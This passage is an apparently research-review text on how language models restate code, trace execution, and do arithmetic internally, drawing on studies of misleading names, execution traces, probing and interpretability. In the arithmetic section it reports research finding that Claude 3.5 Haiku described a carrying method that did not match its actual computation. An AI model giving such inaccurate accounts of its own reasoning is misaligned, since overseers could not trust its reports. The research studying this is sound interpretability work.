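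Models sometimes invent functions even when the prompt includes documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) gave models descriptions of recent changes to libraries. When a model failed to adopt a newly added function, it used a nonexistent one 63 per cent of the time. *XREPOTEST* (2026) had models write tests for existing projects. In the programming language Go, showing them more of the project reduced invented packages from 23 to 4 per cent of all API errors, while invented functions rose from 71 to 86 per cent. These are shares of the errors that remained, so invented functions may not have become more common. But models evidently still made up plausible functions for the right package.

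### Wrong names beside correct comments

The pseudocode for `os.kill` had a doubtful heading above a correct description. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, produced the same combination on purpose with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One of his two JavaScript programs simulates points that repel each other. He changed the name of the repulsion strength to `attraction`, and the name of the damping that slows the points down to `amplification`. He then ran the program through an obfuscator, a tool that makes code hard to read without changing what it does. Among other changes, the obfuscator moved the names into an encoded table.

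Claude had to turn the result back into readable code. In every run with the standard instructions, it decoded the table and used the wrong names, both for this program and for a second one that finds the shortest path. But in 15 of 17 runs on the simulation, Claude put the wrong name beside a comment or explanation that described the operation correctly. For example, it called a variable `attraction` and added a comment about the strength of the repulsion. Claude had corrected names like these when the original program was readable.

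Asking Claude to check the names against the mathematics made no difference, nor did a warning that the table might be deceptive: `attraction` and `amplification` appeared in all 12 runs of that experiment. A different task did help:

| Task | Runs with `attraction` in the code | Runs with `amplification` in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate the program | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
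| Write a fresh implementation | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Whether Claude made a mistake under the basic instruction is debatable. Someone who deobfuscates a program usually wants the original back, and the names in the table were the original names as far as Claude could tell. Guzmán Lorenzo acknowledges this interpretation. It is consistent with Claude keeping even absurd names, such as `combustion` for the repulsion, but less so with the runs in which he asked Claude to check the names. When he replaced all the names with a consistent set of engineering terms, Claude corrected them, perhaps because they obviously belonged to another subject.

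The study covers only two programs and essentially one model, and Guzmán Lorenzo counted the correct comments himself, knowing which names were wrong. Still, it shows why a single word in a restatement is poor evidence of what a model has understood. Anyone who read only Claude's variable names would conclude that it had confused repulsion with attraction, but the comments contradict that.

### Comments on faulty code

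Comments can go wrong in the same way as names, by describing what code should do instead of what it does. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) had three models write comments for Java methods and checked the 540 comments by hand. About a fifth of the best model's comments contained errors, and some gave a method a purpose it didn't have.

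A restatement of buggy code can describe what the code was meant to do or what it actually does. If a function called `is_palindrome` wrongly rejects some palindromes, "checks whether a text is a palindrome" describes the intention, while an accurate restatement would mention the texts it gets wrong. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues repaired bugs by having models restate code and then turn the restatement back into code. Their results suggest that models often describe the intention, or that they restore it when they write the code again.

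Twist and Zhang (2025), in *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, varied what the writer knew. Eight models summarised 164 short Python functions, each with one deliberately inserted bug. The same model then wrote the function again from the summary and the function's name. These are averages over the eight models:

| Instruction for the summary | Rebuilt functions that passed all tests (%) |
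|---|---|
| Summarise the code | 38 |
| Summarise it and infer the expected functionality | 38 |
| Summarise it, knowing that it contains at least one bug | 57 |

When the request was neutral and didn't mention a bug, the function rebuilt from the summary behaved as intended in more than a third of cases. Asking explicitly for the expected functionality made no difference on average. When the rebuilt function failed, the test results can't show whether the summary described the bug faithfully or was wrong in some other way. GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest success rate after neutral summaries, 26 per cent, and the highest when told about the bug, 65 per cent. This may be because it usually described the code as written but could find the bug when prompted to look for one.

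Accurate comments on faulty code also have a disadvantage, because they can make a bug look deliberate. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) gave repair models comments that another model had generated from the faulty code. The repair models did no better with these comments, and some did slightly worse.

Incorrect comments mislead models more generally. When Lam and colleagues inserted comments that contradicted the code, the accuracy of output predictions fell by an average of 13.5 points. Similar messages in print statements lowered accuracy about as much, although these statements ran without affecting the value the models had to predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only 6 to 7 points to misleading comments, but on one of the two datasets it lost 32 when comments gave a plausible but false hint about the result. Written reasoning reduced but did not eliminate these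 losses. Three models trained to reason at length resisted most of the changes, but they produced two to three times as much text.

### When relying on names is reasonable

Programmers choose names to tell readers what code does, and most names are accurate. A model that ignored them would lose good evidence, particularly about a library call whose code it can't see. Shen and colleagues say that models shouldn't disregard names, but they think models give names too much weight when the code contradicts them.

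People rely on names too. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared small models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the outputs of short functions in an earlier study. The students were right in 40 per cent of cases with the original names and 38 per cent with misleading ones. Beginners' accuracy fell from 34 to 26 per cent, and intermediate students' from 45 to 38. The most experienced students improved from 40 to 56 per cent, but there were few answers in each group, so this may be chance. The strongest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was unaffected by meaningless names, but its accuracy fell from 64 to 52 per cent with misleading ones. It was more accurate than the students as a whole with every type of name, although misleading names reduced its accuracy more.

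Relying on a name is a fault when the visible code shows what the program does and the model still follows the name. This happened in roughly a quarter of the choices between a program's own description and that of the donor program whose names it had borrowed. Shen and colleagues tried to correct this by telling models that names might be wrong, or by having them replace the names before answering. Both methods helped somewhat, but neither closed the gap. They also trained smaller models on code with placeholders in place of names. CodeT5's summaries of programs with borrowed names improved from 11.7 to 15.0 on the word-overlap score, but its summaries of ordinary programs fell from 22.6 to 20.9. Since most code has accurate names, this training isn't worthwhile for anyone who doesn't expect misleading ones.

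## Control flow: pseudocode and step-by-step traces against real execution

Control flow allows a much stricter check than syntax trees or comments, which take some interpretation to judge because two different versions can both be right. A model can restate a run of a program as an *execution trace*, which lists the lines in the order they run, along with the values of the variables. Python can record the same list while it runs the program, so researchers can compare the two line by line, without a similarity score or a second model that rebuilds the code.

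### One run and every run

Pseudocode describes every run a program could make, while a trace describes only one. The difference shows in a short program with a loop and a branch:

```
1  best = 0
2  for x in [3, 8, 5]:
3      if x > best:
4          best = x
5  print(best)
```

Pseudocode for a program might read "start with 0, go through the list, and switch to any number larger than the current one", which describes what the program does for every list of numbers. "Find the largest number" sounds just as good and is right for [3, 8, 5], but for [−2, −5] the program prints 0, not −2. Someone checking the pseudocode by running examples would need to try a list of only negative numbers to find the error.

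A trace for [3, 8, 5] has only one correct version. Python runs lines 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 2 and 5, and prints 8. Suppose a model wrongly decides in the first round that 3 is not greater than 0, and skips line 4:

| x | `best` after this round in Python | `best` after this round in the model's trace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |

The model still arrives at 8, because 8 is greater than both 3 and 0 and replaces the wrong value. A test that checks only outputs would count this trace as correct. For the list [8, 3, 5], the same slip in the first round would produce 5, and the test would fail. So whether a wrong step changes the output depends on the input as well as the mistake.

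### Mistakes in written traces

Most studies of code execution score only the model's final answer. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) also examines the reasoning the models wrote out. It tests four reasoning models, which are trained to write a long series of steps before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and an OpenAI model that the paper calls o4-mini in some places and GPT-4o in others.

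The models predicted the outputs of 427 Python programs: 164 short exercises and 263 harder programs from programming competitions. Each program had five ordinary inputs, five edge cases (such as an empty string or the largest allowed number) and two invalid inputs that the models should have recognised as errors. Between 85 and 98 per cent of the predictions were right, depending on the model and the kind of input. The models failed nearly twice as often on edge cases as on ordinary inputs.

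Three of the researchers then labelled the traces that had led to wrong answers, noting where each one first departed from the real run and why it failed as a whole. For valid inputs, their counts add up to 1,400 failures of nine types:

| Type of error | Example | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 | 48 |
| Indexing | reading the wrong element of a list | 9 |
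| Misreported output | reaching "aaayyyaba" but answering "aaayyyaab" | 8 |
| Skipped statements | leaving out an update inside a loop | 8 |
| Unchecked assumption | taking 2,639 for a prime number, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 | 7 |
| Misread input | mistaking the length of the input | 7 |
| Control flow | treating a false condition as true | 6 |
| Misread built-in function | getting the result of `split()` wrong | 4 |
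| Hallucination | reporting a runtime error that doesn't occur | 2 |

Control-flow errors rank seventh by count in Abdollahi and colleagues' data, although their summary ranks them second. The category is narrow and leaves out some errors involving loops. For example, Claude read `range(-11, 0, -1)` as the numbers from −11 up to −1, which was classed as an indexing error. The expression counts down from −11, which is already below the stop value of 0, so it produces no numbers and the loop never runs. Some of the skipped statements were also inside loops. Even so, indexing, skipped statements and control flow together make up less than a quarter of the failures, half as many as computation errors. Branching doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. The programs that models got wrong had an average cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) of 2.8,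 compared with 4.1 for those they got right.

Two of the errors with built-in functions are quite different. In one, Claude misjudged what `split()` does to a string. The rules are easy to mix up. With two spaces between the letters, `'a  b'.split()` returns only the letters, while `'a  b'.split(' ')` also returns an empty string between them. The other program called `hashlib.md5()`, which turns a text into a code of fixed length through a long series of bit operations, and Claude gave the wrong code. It may have known what the function is for but been unable to carry it out, like the models that failed to run compression programs in Maveli and colleagues' benchmark.

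The researchers also tried to repair 439 of the computation errors. They calculated the correct value with a line of Python, gave it to the model together with the correct part of its trace, and had it continue from there. This corrected 258 of the answers. In the other cases, the model failed to use the new value in its reasoning or made further mistakes later.

The researchers only labelled traces that ended in a wrong answer, so they would have counted a trace like the one for `best` as a success. The study shows well how failed traces go wrong, but it can't show how many successful traces contain mistakes.

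### Loops and branches in compiled code

A control-flow graph is the most exact restatement of all the runs a program could make. Jiang and colleagues translated 164 short C++ programs into LLVM's intermediate representation, then asked GPT-4 and four other models of its generation to write a control-flow graph for each. The compiler supplied the correct graphs. GPT-4 did best but got only 39 graphs entirely right. Three of the others got between 14 and 16, and Code Llama got none, partly because many programs were too long for these models to process.

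In Jiang and colleagues' study, GPT-4's main problem seems to have been dividing the instructions into the right blocks, which are the nodes of the graph. It failed to do this in 114 programs. In the 50 programs where it succeeded, it got every edge right in 39. Jiang and colleagues instead conclude that the models struggled with branches and loops, and they report that GPT-4 reconstructed only 9 of 125 loop edges. That 9 may be a number of programs, not edges, because adding it to the 39 complete graphs and a figure of 2 for conditional branches gives exactly 50. The other models' figures add up in the same way.

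The other tasks give better evidence about loops and branches. When the models turned the compiled code back into C++, they sometimes left out whole `if` statements inside loops. Their summaries usually gave the right number and types of inputs, but often omitted the conditions and what the loops repeated.

The models also had to simulate the programs and decide which of several statements about their results were true. The logs they wrote for this task typically had five to seven broad steps, such as understanding the function, analysing the input and performing the operations. For a program that removes all strings of odd length from a list and sorts the rest, the model skipped the removal and went on to the sorting. Such a log is closer to pseudocode based on a general idea of the program than to the trace it resembles. Comparing it with a real run would immediately reveal the difference.

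GPT-4 judged all the statements correctly for 118 programs in the original C++ and for 59 in compiled form. Compiled code is longer and keeps few of the descriptive names, and renaming things in ordinary code also lowered accuracy in experiments. In 35 of the 164 cases, GPT-4 guessed from a function's name or from a pattern in the expected results. For instance, a model might assume from the name alone that a function called `maximum` picks out the largest elements. All of these models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

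### Finding an input for a given path

In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse task by giving a model the path a program had taken and asking for an input that would make the program take it again. In the program above, line 4 ran in the first and second rounds but not in the third. The lists [3, 8, 5] and [1, 2, 2] both fit this path, but [3, 5, 8] doesn't, because line 4 would run three times.

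To check an answer, the researchers ran the program on the proposed input and compared the two paths statement by statement. An input counted only if the whole path matched, so a model is much less likely to pass this test by luck than one that asks it to predict the output. The test checks the order in which lines run, but not the values of the variables or the steps in the model's reasoning.

The 509 paths came from solutions to 210 problems on LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. They were long, with an average of 233 statements, of which 103 were branches or loop headers. Tags in the path gave the number of each loop round and showed whether each condition had been true. The researchers then removed the loop counters, and in a further test the conditions as well. These are the percentages of paths that some of the 14 models matched:

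| Model | All tags | No loop counters | No loop counters or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 65.6 | 50.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-thinking | 65.0 | 53.6 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.4 | 53.8 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.8 | 37.9 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.6 | 45.8 | 15.3 |

The first three, which are reasoning models, had little advantage on paths with fewer than ten branches. On paths with 10 to 50 branches, the best of them stayed above 60 per cent, while the other models dropped quickly. Beyond 50 branches, nearly all models were below 40 per cent for most path lengths.

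The drop in the last column is striking because the untagged path still contains most of the same information. If line 4 follows line 3, the condition was true, and a reader can count the loop iterations. But the model has to work this out about a hundred times without a mistake. Skill at writing code didn't help much. Qwen3-coder, a larger model specialised in programming, matched only 36.2 per cent of the paths with all tags, fewer than the general Qwen3-235B.

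In one of its successes, DeepSeek-R1 counted the rounds of a loop to work out that the input list had six elements. It then collected the conditions the elements had to meet, tried values, and checked the result by simulating the program on it. This is a sensible method. The matching path shows that the input was right, but not that the model found it by the steps it wrote down.

### Training on real runs

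Most language models learn about execution indirectly, from code and from text about code. In *CWM* (2025), a team at Meta presents Code World Model, an open 32-billion-parameter model also trained on records of real runs. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before and after each line. Given the source code, the model learned to predict the record, alternating between the variables' values and the next line to run.

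The team tested it on CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions in which the model has to predict the output for a given input. They compared several ways of getting to the answer, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model earned rewards for solving programming and mathematics problems:

| What the model writes before its answer | Correct before this stage (%) | Correct after it (%) |
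|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| Nothing, with the question in the trace format | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| A full trace | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Free reasoning in words | 83.3 | 94.3 |

Before reinforcement learning, the full trace was the most reliable method. Reinforcement learning then improved free reasoning by 11 points but hardly changed the traces. Free reasoning also used more tokens, 1,164 on average compared with 497. Strictly recording what Python does is therefore not necessarily the best way for a model to find the output, perhaps because ordinary language lets it double-check a result or treat a repetitive loop as a whole. Since an open model of this size reached 94 per cent in September 2025, CRUXEval can hardly distinguish between the much stronger models of late 2026.

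The team also compared the traces with the real runs step by step, which few studies do. On CRUXEval, 96.9 per cent of the predicted variable states and 96.5 per cent of the predicted lines were exactly right, and 88.0 per cent of the traces ended in the correct output. A typical trace has about 20 states, judging by its length. If the wrong states were spread evenly, only about half of the traces would have none. Since far more than half gave the right output, the errors must either be concentrated in a small share of the traces or often leave the output unchanged, as in the `best` example. *CWM* does not report how many traces with a wrong step still gave the correct output, which would settle this.

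Predicting how code will run is also a fairly specific skill. The team trained smaller models with and without the traces. Training on the traces raised CRUXEval scores from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent, but the share of real software bugs the models fixed stayed about the same, at 18.6 per cent without the traces and 18.4 per cent with them.

The traces also gave no clear advantage on whether a program stops for every possible input. A trace can't show that a program never stops, because the trace would never end. On 230 programs, half of which run forever for some input, Code World Model scored 94 per cent when it could reason first, and so did Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size from another developer. Without reasoning, Code World Model scored 37 per cent, less than the 50 per cent it would have got by always answering that the program stops.

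Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models on traces in plain English. They recorded real runs, then had Qwen3-32B rewrite each record as an explanation. These explanations could summarise a long loop or give a step's purpose. Training on about 80 million of them raised Qwen2.5-7B's CRUXEval score from 48.5 to 75.5 per cent, and the 3-billion-parameter version's score from 37.5 to 68.0 per cent.

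The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter model to predict the outputs of competition programs, and it reached 79.7 per cent on one set of programs. Without the English traces it still reached 75.7 per cent, so training that checked only whether its outputs were right accounted for much of its ability. Calculations such as multiplying large numbers or taking logarithms remained its main weakness, which fits Abdollahi and colleagues' study, where computation errors predominated.

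Maimon and colleagues also had models simulate their own programs. They gave Code World Model further training in both solving problems and predicting outputs. On one set of competition problems, it correctly predicted the outputs of its own solutions in 80.2 per cent of cases, compared with 57.7 for the original version. When it used these predictions to revise its solutions before submitting them, it solved 63.2 per cent of the problems. It solved 65.3 per cent when it received the results of real runs, and a version trained only to solve problems solved 60.8 per cent. Models without this training did worse when they followed the same procedure. Qwen3-32B fell from 44.7 to 34.1 per cent, and the researchers saw such models mispredict outputs and ignore the feedback.

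Training on true traces makes a model's traces more accurate. But these traces describe what Python does, and the training rewards any internal calculation that produces matching text. A model could recognise immediately that the `best` program looks for a maximum, then fill in the correct rounds.

Maimon and colleagues' training didn't require even the text to be right at every step. They discarded an explanation only if its final output was wrong, and the reinforcement learning rewarded only the output. An explanation that skipped line 4 in the first round but ended with 8 would have passed both checks, although Qwen3-32B was unlikely to make such a mistake because it was given the real record.

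### Available and ready answers

Hidden states can show how a model arrives at an output when it writes no steps. In experiments with single-digit answers, Chen and colleagues ended the prompt just before the answer and examined the hidden state at the last position after every layer. They call the answer *available* from the first layer where a linear probe identifies it. They call it *ready* from the first layer where the probe is right and the model's remaining layers can also turn the hidden state into the correct digit without access to the code.

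They tested the second condition with a method they call *context-stripped decoding*:

1. Run the model on the program followed by the question, and save the hidden state at the last position after the chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the question alone, and replace the hidden state at the same layer and position with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the score they give to each possible answer.
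4. Subtract the scores that the question alone produces without any replacement, and take the highest result.

The last step is necessary because the question alone strongly biases the answer towards the digit 1. To check the method, the researchers also left the code in the prompt and blocked the later layers from reading it. Accuracy rose from layer to layer in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.98.

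In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the gap between the two stages averaged 10.7 layers. Across the 16 models studied, the average gap ranged from 24 to 42 per cent of the model's depth.

The most informative comparison is between a loop and the same steps written out. Starting from p = 2 and q = 6, both of these programs end with p = 7:

```
Loop                        Written out

for i in range(3):          p, q = q, p + 1
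    p, q = q, p + 1         p, q = q, p + 1
                            p, q = q, p + 1
```

One might expect the second version to be easier, since the model doesn't have to keep track of the number of rounds. In fact, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did worse on it. These are the results for about 4,000 programs of each kind, leaving out the 1.6 per cent in which the probe never found the answer:

| What happened to the correct answer | Loop (%) | Written out (%) |
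|---|---|---|
| Became ready, and the model gave it | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| Became ready, but the model gave another answer | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| Never became ready, and the late layers favoured one wrong digit | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Never became ready, and the late layers favoured no digit clearly | 23.8 | 34.9 |

The answer became available at about the same depth in both versions, but it became ready less often when the steps were written out. For programs that update two variables, as in the example, the researchers traced part of the difference to the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each position separately. They copied the MLP's output in two late layers from the run with the loop into the matching run with the steps written out. This closed 83 per cent of the gap in the score for the correct digit and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Inserting the MLP output from an unrelated program into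 one of these layers corrected none. They established this only for one model and one type of program, and in related experiments the component responsible varied between model families.

Python makes the same three updates in both versions, so correct traces of the two would show the same sequence of values. But the model processed the versions differently enough that the answer became usable in only one. A correct trace can therefore describe what both programs do without showing how the model's handling of them differed.

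In almost a third of the loops, the correct digit was ready at some layer, but later layers replaced it and the model gave a wrong output. In a sample of these cases, the researchers mixed the earlier hidden state back in two layers further on, which restored the correct answer in 46 per cent of them. Across all six types of program, the model also answered correctly in 17.7 per cent of the cases in which the answer had never become ready, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Some of these answers probably depended on information that the later layers took directly from the code.

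The stage at which the model failed depended on the type of program. As the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, the share of answers that were ready but then lost rose from 25 to 48 per cent. With nested function calls, the answer more often never became ready. The share of cases in which it never became ready and no digit clearly led rose from 19 per cent with one call to 57 per cent with three.

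## Arithmetic: written formulas against internal calculation

When GPT-4o restated code as an arithmetic expression, it turned `for i in L` into ∀i : i ∈ L ("for all i in L") and `sum(i)` into Σ(i). Li and colleagues suggest that the model draws on mathematics it learned elsewhere, and that a shared notation for different calculations helps it follow how values move through a program. They also propose giving models formulas instead of prose for programming tasks that involve a lot of calculation. Both ideas assume that the formula means the same as the program.

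### What a formula leaves out

A Python loop takes the elements of a list one after another. The symbol ∀ instead introduces a claim about all of them, which is either true or false, so strictly speaking the sigma has no numbers to add. Most readers will guess what the formula means, but they still have to decide what sort of collection L is. The symbol ∈ usually means membership of a set, and a set contains each element only once. For L = [[1, 2], 3, 3], the nested-sum line adds 3, 3 and 3 and returns 9. If L is read as a set, its only elements are the list [1, 2] and the number 3, so the formula gives 6.

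Mathematicians avoid this problem by numbering the positions:

```
Σ v(L[k])  for k = 1, 2, …, n,   where n is the length of L
```

The 3 now counts at both position 2 and position 3, so the total is 9. A round trip would hide the ambiguity, as it hid GPT-4o's misplaced plus sign, because the reader would write `for i in L` again.

Formulas also describe ideal numbers, whereas computers round:

| Calculation | In mathematics | On a computer |
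|---|---|---|
| −7 divided by 2 | −3.5 | −4 for `-7 // 2` in Python, −3 for `-7 / 2` in C |
| 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30000000000000004 |
| 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6000000000000001 from left to right, 0.6 starting with 0.2 + 0.3 |

Python's `//` rounds down to the next whole number, while C drops whatever follows the decimal point. A fraction bar doesn't show this difference, so a careful restatement of the Python version would need the symbol for rounding down, ⌊−7/2⌋. The other two rows differ because computers store decimal fractions in binary with limited precision and round again after each addition. The result can also depend on the Python version. For L = [0.1, 0.2, 0.3], the nested-sum line returns 0.6000000000000001 in Python 3.11 and 0.6 in Python 3.12, which introduced a more accurate way of summing floating-point numbers.

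None of this matters for Python programs that only add, subtract and multiply whole numbers. A formula that handles repeated elements properly restates such a program exactly, but it still specifies only the result, which a model could compute in many ways.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, calculated 36 + 59 when it had to answer immediately. The researchers approximated the model's computation with a large set of *features*, units that become active in circumstances a person can usually recognise. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what each feature responded to, and traced which features influenced which others. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

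```
Rough size:    about 36 + about 60     →   sum is near 92   ┐

├─→  95
Last digit:    ends in 6 + ends in 9   →   sum ends in 5    ┘
```

The last-digit path works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. Neither path gives the answer by itself. The rough estimate favours numbers around 92 and the last digit favours numbers ending in 5. Together they favour 95, because other numbers ending in 5, such as 85 and 105, are further from 92.

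The model can do without a separate carrying step because its rough estimate comes from the whole numbers instead of their tens digits, so it already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. If the estimate were more than five away from the true sum, the model's answer would presumably be wrong by exactly ten.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. Claude's reply describes a correct method, and its first step resembles the last-digit path, but the researchers found nothing that matched the carrying or the separate addition of the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating during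 training.

The mismatch was found in a single sum, and the method captures only part of the model's computation, so it could have missed a carrying step. The evidence for the last-digit path is stronger because the researchers also intervened on it. The feature for 6 + 9 was active when Claude completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

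Claude also used such features in code. It correctly completed `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards writing 9, but they also passed the 9 to other features. Those features responded to the remaining multiplication and treated the 9 as an intermediate result.

### The same calculation in symbols, words and Python

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested more systematically whether models do arithmetic the same way in different formats. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbolic expressions, word problems and Python code. These were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by how much changing each one affected the probability of the right answer. They then kept the neurons that ranked near the top in all three.

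To test whether these shared neurons were enough, they set all the other neurons in the later layers to their average activity. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer survived:

```
share preserved  =  (s_shared − s_none) / (s_intact − s_none)

s         score of the right answer, divided by the highest score of any answer
shared    only the shared neurons keep their activity in the later layers
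none      every component has its average activity
intact    the model is unchanged
```

For addition and subtraction, this share came close to 1 when the researchers drew the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer in each format. Multiplication and division needed more neurons per layer. Averaging out only the shared neurons quickly damaged the results, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

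Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent of those in multiplication, whereas copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a common mechanism rather than from separate mechanisms.

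The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In the largest model, the researchers copied activity from layer 16 upwards, and from layer 19 onwards a probe could identify the answer more than half the time in all three formats. The copied activity therefore probably contained the finished answer. The experiment's success shows that the later layers represent answers in a form that works across formats, but the model might still compute those answers in different ways for different formats.

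The format certainly affected accuracy. These are the percentages of 2,520 multiplications that each model got right:

| Model | Symbols | Words | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 48.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 49.0 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 65.3 | 96.9 |

All three models did best with Python. This is some evidence against Li and colleagues' suggestion that mathematical notation makes calculations in code easier for models to follow, although the prompts also differed a good deal in length. The difference may arise before the later layers, while the model is still collecting the numbers. Naganna and colleagues left that stage unchanged, and they cite earlier work in which a mechanism that collected the numbers in plain sums failed on word problems and code. The answers in their study were also all between 0 and 999, so they could not test cases where division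 gives different results in Python and C.

### Rules, heuristics and something in between

Most of the shared neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, a result that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or an input with certain digits. One neuron might respond most strongly to results in the nineties and another to results ending in 5. Researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", because many crude rules together produce the right answer, though none of them is a method of addition. A neuron's labels often differed between formats. For addition, 54 per cent of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with only 20 to 25 per cent for the other operations. Many of the rest received partly overlapping labels.

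A collection of such patterns could still be part of a systematic method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three medium-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several dials. The researchers propose that the models add by turning these dials. On a dial with ten marks, moving nine steps on from 6 lands on 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. Someone examining one neuron at a time might see only ranges and remainders and miss the rule behind them. Claude's two paths would fit this scheme quite well, with one giving the size and the other the position on the ten-mark dial.

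Small models can certainly learn to carry. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 models with only a few layers on nothing but addition, subtraction or both, with extra examples of long carries. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. Because the models write the answer from left to right, they have to know about a carry from the last column before they write the first digit. The sum 555 + 448 shows how they manage it:

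| Column | Digits | Sum | Does it produce a carry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 9 | only if the tens do |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | only if the units do |
| Units | 5 + 8 | 13 | yes |

The models label each column "carry", "no carry" or "undecided" (the digits add up to 9), then settle the undecided columns using the ones to their right. Here the carry from the units passes through both other columns, and the answer is 1003. The researchers confirmed this by intervention in four of the models. Switching the deciding carry changed all the answer digits that depended on it and no others. This shows that the architecture behind language models can carry and that interventions can detect it, at least in a model trained for nothing else.

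In a larger general model, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found evidence of carrying that is less clear-cut. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined its hidden states at each digit of the answer. The states seemed to vary smoothly with a quantity that the researchers call the carry potential:

```
potential  =  (sum of the next column) / 10  +  (sum of the one after) / 100  +  …
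carry      =  potential, rounded down
```

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The potential entering the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this potential with some noise and then rounds it down. Noise could easily push a potential of 0.98 above 1 and make the digit one too high, and the model's errors did concentrate near such thresholds. If they are right, the model follows a rule for carrying but applies it imprecisely. Their evidence comes mainly from the last layer and from correlations, so it doesn't establish that the model computes the carry this way in earlier layers. The 2026 paper *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* lists findings for both heuristics and digit-by-digit mechanisms and concludes that nobody has yet unified them.

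### Searching for the carry in Olmo 3

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared the carries inside a model with the carries it writes down. The model was Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers also published versions from earlier in its training. The *imitation version* was trained on examples of good answers. The *preference version* was then trained to recognize which of two answers is better, and the *final version* also went through reinforcement learning.

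Dalton used sums of two numbers with two, four or six digits. Ordinary written addition defines a carry for every column:

```
column total  =  upper digit + lower digit + carry from the right
answer digit  =  column total mod 10
new carry     =  column total / 10, rounded down
```

Linear probes tried to recover these quantities at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table gives their average accuracy over all layers, in per cent:

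| Quantity | Always guessing the commonest value | Imitation version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry into a column | 57.3 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| Carry out of a column | 54.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Answer digit | 25.2 | 22.8 | 22.7 |

The hidden states therefore contained some information about carries, and later training barely changed it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) had also used probes to find carries in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But the Olmo probes may not have found carries at all. With random digits, someone who sees only one of the two units digits can guess correctly 75 per cent of the time whether the units produce a carry, by predicting one whenever the digit is above 5. A probe that picked up the rough size of one digit could therefore do about as well as Dalton's.

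To test whether the model uses carries, Dalton paired sums so that changing one carry should change one digit of the answer. A pair of this kind is:

| Sum | Units | Tens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2132 + 4215 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 6347 |
| 2138 + 4219 | 8 + 9 = 17 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 6357 |

Both answers end in 7. If an intervention transferred only the carry from the second sum to the first, the model should give 6357 for the first.

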